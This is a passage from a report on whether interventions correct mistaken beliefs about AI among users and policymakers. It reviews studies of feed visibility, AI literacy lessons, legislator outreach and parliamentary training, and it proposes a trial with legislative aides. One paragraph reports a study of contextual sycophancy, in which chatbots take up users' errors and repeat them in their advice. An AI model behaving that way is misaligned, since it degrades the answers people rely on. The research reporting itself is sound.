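Officials also have to decide which outcomes to count. A court that looked only at the pooled figures for jobs X and Y would think the men had the better case. A minimum impact ratio can also miss discrimination. Raghavan described a tool that selects Black and white candidates at equal rates but is much worse at identifying the strongest Black candidates. Suppose it selects 20 of 100 people from each group, including 18 of the 20 strongest white candidates but only eight of the 20 strongest Black candidates. The impact ratio is 1, but the tool rejects 12 of the strongest Black candidates and only two of the strongest white ones.

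Officials mostly need statistics to understand all this, not knowledge of how the software reads a CV, because pooled figures would be just as misleading if people had made all the decisions. They can also learn the relevant statistics without relying on vendors. In New York, much of this knowledge came from academics and campaign groups, who had explained the main problems to the Council a year before it passed the law.

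## Which interventions have corrected mistaken beliefs

As is typical, nobody tested whether New York's council members understood hiring software any better after hearing these explanations. Researchers have tested what ordinary users learn, with mixed results, but with policymakers they have mostly measured attention, such as how many officials open an email or attend a course. Attention is easy to measure, whereas finding out whether officials can now predict a system's behaviour requires a test, and finding out whether they write better rules takes much longer.

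### Showing people what a feed leaves out

Eslami and colleagues (2015) asked 40 Facebook users whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed, so they expected to see the post. If they missed it, they thought it would be because they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers then used FeedVis to show participants the hidden posts. Of the 25 participants, 15 were very surprised by how many there were. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in their feed didn't post. One participant had taken a friend's absence to mean that the two of them weren't close.

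Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry, including some who had already known about the filtering. But more than half of the 40 came to appreciate the filtering during the session, partly because many of the hidden posts were things like birthday wishes between other people. When the researchers let them rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with Facebook's choice of whose posts to show, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

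Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Eslami and colleagues say that 83% of them had changed how they used Facebook, but also count nine who reported no change, which would make the figure 70%. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings for the first time. Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, though one had stopped using Facebook.

FeedVis very probably corrected the belief that the feed shows everything, because participants could see the missing posts. The evidence that they learned how the ranking works is weaker. Some began liking their own posts to spread them further, but nobody checked whether this worked. The study had no comparison group, and the people who ignored the email may have changed nothing.

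People had not learned about the filter from years of using Facebook, but all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group already knew about it. Facebook shows page managers how many people each post has reached, and seeing those numbers had made them suspicious. People who run pages may be more curious to begin with. If they did learn from the numbers, a platform could correct this belief fairly easily by showing all users how many people their posts reach.

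### Feed cards

Knowing that a feed is filtered doesn't tell anyone what the filter favours. Edelson, working with Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, has designed a "feed card" for this, a kind of nutrition label for feeds. It shows where a feed's posts come from, which data has most influence on the ranking, and how the feed scores on four scales:

- usage intensity, or whether the feed favours active responses such as comments over passive watching
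- specificity, or how narrowly it targets each person's interests
- novelty, or how often it tries unfamiliar material
- timeliness, or how strongly it favours recent posts.

The three researchers used patents, academic papers, leaked documents and company blog posts to describe Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube. The card is a prototype, and Edelson reports no test of whether it helps anyone understand a feed. It might help people predict how two platforms will differ, for example that one will show older videos. It would be less useful for predicting which of two posts will rank higher, because many different formulas can give a feed a "high" score for usage intensity. Popowski and colleagues found that people predict a ranking well only if it matches an idea they already have. Researchers could test the card by giving it to half the participants in a similar experiment.

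### Videos about what a chatbot is

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* describes two experiments with videos. In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7.

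The companion video, which lasted a few minutes, led people to attribute more of a mind to chatbots. Those who watched it gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine video, which explained how chatbots work, and the tool video made no detectable difference to these ratings.

Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, by about half a point out of seven. But viewers as a group gave much the same ratings as people who had watched no video.

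In August 2025 the researchers tested whether the videos affected behaviour. They showed 604 new participants eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made participants somewhat warier of contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. This wariness is useful, but chatbots can also give wrong answers that don't contradict themselves.

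Using Theta may have lowered people's opinion of it more than the videos did. Among participants who watched the companion video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities before the questions gave an average rating of 5.83, and those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41.

### Teaching people to doubt the right answers

A lesson about AI can make people more sceptical without making them better at telling good answers from bad. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that explained that it predicts the next token, described its limitations and gave advice on using it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

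| | Longer text | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Difference | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Students who had read the longer text accepted fewer correct and incorrect recommendations, but only the drop for correct ones was statistically significant. They made the wrong choice about whether to follow ChatGPT 43% of the time, compared with 37.5% in the other group. This resembles the result for the benefit reviewers, who overruled some errors but changed a larger number of correct results to wrong ones.

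The same students were more likely to say that the text had taught them how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They had learned the correct answer to the Searchlight survey's question about what a chatbot does, but knowing it didn't help them spot a mistake in a puzzle. The experiment, with only 36 students, was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier work by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

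Telling people to be suspicious doesn't seem to work either. TRR 318, a research centre in Paderborn, reports an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI whose quality declined over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

### Practice at predicting

A French workshop had better results, possibly because pupils practised making predictions. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-hour session for 13- to 15-year-olds. After an explanation of how language models work and fail, the pupils worked in small groups. They read a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

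Two days later, the pupils did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils. The 76 pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among 40 pupils who hadn't attended. The two groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance). When workshop pupils used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher marks.

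This looks much more like discrimination than general distrust, but the statistical test for whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently was inconclusive. Timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop missed the exercises, and nobody knows how much the pupils remembered a month later.

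Even good teaching can leave part of the problem unsolved, because chatbots also pick up users' mistakes and repeat them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that training in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to copy a participant's wrong ranking directly. But participants' errors still got into its advice and made both the advice and the final answers worse.

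### Why asking people what they learned isn't enough

Clerc and colleagues also gave pupils questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking, but the scores did not reliably predict how well the pupils handled the chatbot. This is a problem because most tests of AI literacy are questionnaires of this kind. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI-literacy scales, only three of which measured performance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also describe a mismatch between people's self-reports and their results on objective tests.

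Using AI can widen the gap between perceived and actual competence. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Fernandes et al., 2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with a chatbot's help. They scored about three points above a comparison norm but overestimated their scores by about four points. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, which seems to describe the same research, adds that people who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more. Confident people may simply use AI more and learn about it along the way, so this doesn't mean that courses cause overconfidence. But it is a reason not to judge a course by how competent people feel at the end of it.

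Explanations of individual AI decisions can also give people an illusion of explanatory depth. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues which found that people thought they understood such explanations better than they did.

### Asking people to explain a policy

Asking people to explain how a policy works can correct the illusion that they understand it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked Americans to rate how well they understood policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then to explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not moderate their positions.

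The result was attractive because it suggested that having people spend an hour explaining policies could calm a political argument. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to reproduce it in three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become more moderate.

The exercise seems to lower confidence fairly reliably but do little to change minds about policy. The lower confidence might still be useful for AI oversight, because a council member who has just failed to explain how publishing a feed's code would show why a post went viral may be more willing to ask someone who knows. But the exercise doesn't supply the right explanation, and a legislator who is less sure could turn to either an independent expert or a lobbyist.

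### Emailing 7,300 state legislators

The largest experiment on policymakers and AI measured whether they would open the material they were sent. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI policy lab at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email nearly all US state legislators, about 7,300 people. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control message gave only basic background on the think tank. The messages also stressed either economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones.

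Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The stories produced a relative increase in engagement of 30% over the control message, and expert information did about equally well. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had engaged with the control message, about 130 would have engaged with a story. Focusing on economic or ethical issues made no clear difference to engagement in either party.

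Legislators from states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage, which is encouraging. But so were those from well-staffed legislatures, which probably needed the help least.

None of this shows that anyone learned anything. Someone who read about Robert Williams would find out that facial recognition can make a serious mistake, but not how often it does, or whether the error came from the software, the photograph or the police. They might then support a good law or a useless one. Schiff and Schiff take the result as a reason not to underestimate stories, which is sound advice for getting a legislator's attention. The result also means that a vivid story could spread a misconception as efficiently as an accurate belief.

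### Fellowships, boot camps and assessment offices

Another approach is to give policymakers staff who understand the technology. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes several programmes that do this in Washington. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place technical experts in congressional offices, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff. Stanford University runs an annual boot camp for congressional aides. None of these programmes seems to have published a test of what the officials learned, or a comparison of bills from offices with and without a fellow.

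At least one first-hand account describes influence on a bill. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) recounts a year as a science fellow in Senator Mark Kelly's office. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on Mars rovers, analysed other people's AI bills, trained staff and helped write a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers about AI. When the office looked for a Republican partner, it got replies like "Can you make it cost $0?" Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in July 2024. A version combined with another bill followed in May 2025, without the national strategy or any funding. Two months later, it was waiting for a committee to consider it.

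The fellow clearly affected what the office produced. It is less clear whether this corrected anyone's beliefs, and it may not have needed to. By Keil's standard, an office can do well if it knows whom to trust, and a fellow who works nearby is easy to ask. But the office may lose the fellow's knowledge when the fellow leaves. Critics quoted by Transformer also worry that some fellowships have links to the technology industry, in which case the office may be trusting the wrong person.

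A permanent office avoids the first problem. From 1972 until the mid-1990s, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports. A board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved each study. By the end, the office cost $22 million a year. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office has done some of the same work, growing from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

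Advocates of a new assessment office can point to the old office's output and reputation, but Transformer reports no measurement of whether legislators who received the old office's reports understood the subject better or wrote better laws. This would have been difficult to measure because committees asked for reports on subjects they already cared about, so any difference in their bills could have come from that interest rather than from the reports.

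Rules can also improve through ordinary objections, like those that removed the strict demand for error-free data from the EU's AI Act.

### Training in parliaments

Parliaments have started to train their own members and staff. The IPU's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026) describes programmes in Austria, Zambia and France. In Austria, more than two-thirds of parliamentary staff have completed basic training, which covers what AI can and can't do, the law, and ethics. That completion rate is high, but it doesn't measure what staff can now do.

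Zambia's National Assembly came closest to measuring learning. Its survey of members and staff found widespread misconceptions about AI, and 92% of respondents wanted continuous training. The Assembly then held a two-day workshop and designed separate training for members, administrators and IT staff. Its ICT director recommends such surveys because they create a baseline for tracking progress. The IPU reports no second survey, so it isn't known whether the workshop corrected the misconceptions. Some of the first survey's results were also self-assessments, such as the 59% of respondents who indicated that they understood the ethical issues.

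France's National Assembly combined training with a charter on AI use. The charter allows staff to put only public information into cloud-based tools and requires a person to check AI-assisted work before anyone uses it. Some hesitant staff became more willing to attend training once they knew the rules. But the training covers how to use AI safely at work, so an aide can follow the charter and still mistakenly expect published code to explain how a feed behaves.

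The IPU's *Developing AI literacy* suggests a course for members of parliament that has a similar limitation. The course covers basic concepts, uses in parliament, risks, governance and ethics, but machine learning is listed as a separate topic only for technical staff. According to the outline, members will be able to "confidently engage in AI-related policy discussions" by the end. The outline includes no test of this, and the experiments on users suggest that confidence is easier to build than understanding.

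### The literacy duty in the AI Act

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organisations that develop or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who work with those systems. The European Commission said at the time that organisations did not have to measure what their employees knew.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the AI literacy duty with encouragement (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept a duty (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Under the compromise, in force since 27 July 2026, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular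 level for any individual (quoted in Bundesnetzagentur, *AI literacy*). National authorities were due to begin enforcement on 3 August 2026, according to guidance summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon.

The old wording required more than anyone could check. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) points out that researchers developed the existing validated tests for students and the general public, not for workplaces. It recommends developing a good test before anyone issues certificates, which could otherwise encourage box-ticking. But an organisation that only has to show that it took measures has less reason to find out whether they worked. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, advises organisations to record who attended which training and to evaluate the results regularly, but it has no required test for them to use.

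Article 4 also does little for the people who write AI rules. It requires a ministry that uses a chatbot to support the AI literacy of the staff who use it. The duty doesn't cover the work of drafting a law on chatbots, and the official who does that work may never use one.

### A trial with legislative staff

Legislative aides would be the best people to start with, because they draft amendments, are easier to recruit than members, and in some cases already apply for courses. If a boot camp had more applicants than places, its organisers could draw lots and compare those who got in with those who didn't. Giving everyone a half-day session would be fairer still. Half would attend an ordinary briefing on how AI works, and the other half would spend the same time predicting what real systems will do, watching the result and working out why they were wrong.

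A trial wouldn't need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, using the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

aides in each group, or 126 in all. That is almost exactly the number of state legislative offices (129) that completed the survey by Jacobson and colleagues. A half-day session asks much more of people than a questionnaire, so the researchers should recruit perhaps 180 to allow for dropouts. They should take only one aide per office, because colleagues would talk to each other.

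The main test would be a set of about twenty predictions that neither session had covered. The researchers would run the systems first, so that every question had a known answer.

| Change | Question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An employer deletes the column for sex and retrains its hiring model | Will the model select men and women at equal rates? | No, if other columns act as proxies |
| A company deletes a famous song from its data files but leaves the model alone | Will the model stop reciting it? | No |
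| A platform cuts the coefficient for replies | Will posts that provoke replies rank lower? | Yes |
| A city corrects the allowance in the database its chatbot searches | Will the chatbot quote the new figure? | Usually yes |

About half the questions should have "yes" as the answer. If most answers were "no", an aide who had learned only to distrust everything would score well despite making the same mistake as Puppart and Aru's students.

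Aides would give a probability for each answer, which allows the researchers to measure overconfidence too. A standard penalty is

(probability given to "yes" − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. An aide who is 90% sure that deleting the column will equalise the rates, and is wrong, gets a penalty of 0.81. One who says 50% gets 0.25, and one who says 20% gets 0.04. Answering 50% to everything produces an average of 0.25, so any aide who scores worse than that would have done better to admit to knowing nothing.

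The aides would also get a one-page bill to amend. One clause might order a platform to publish its source code "so that users can see why a post reached them", and another might contain a sensible reporting duty. Experts who didn't know which session an aide had attended would judge whether the aide fixed the bad clause and left the good one alone. All the aides would answer a new set of prediction questions three months later.

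Real legislation would be harder to use as a measure than the practice bill. Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026, but few of the 126 aides would draft a relevant clause in the following year, and their bosses might overrule them. The practice bill is a rather artificial substitute, since aides amend it without any lobbying. If the aides' predictions improved but their amendments didn't, better teaching about AI would probably not be enough to improve the rules, and the next trial should look at how aides turn what they know into legal text.
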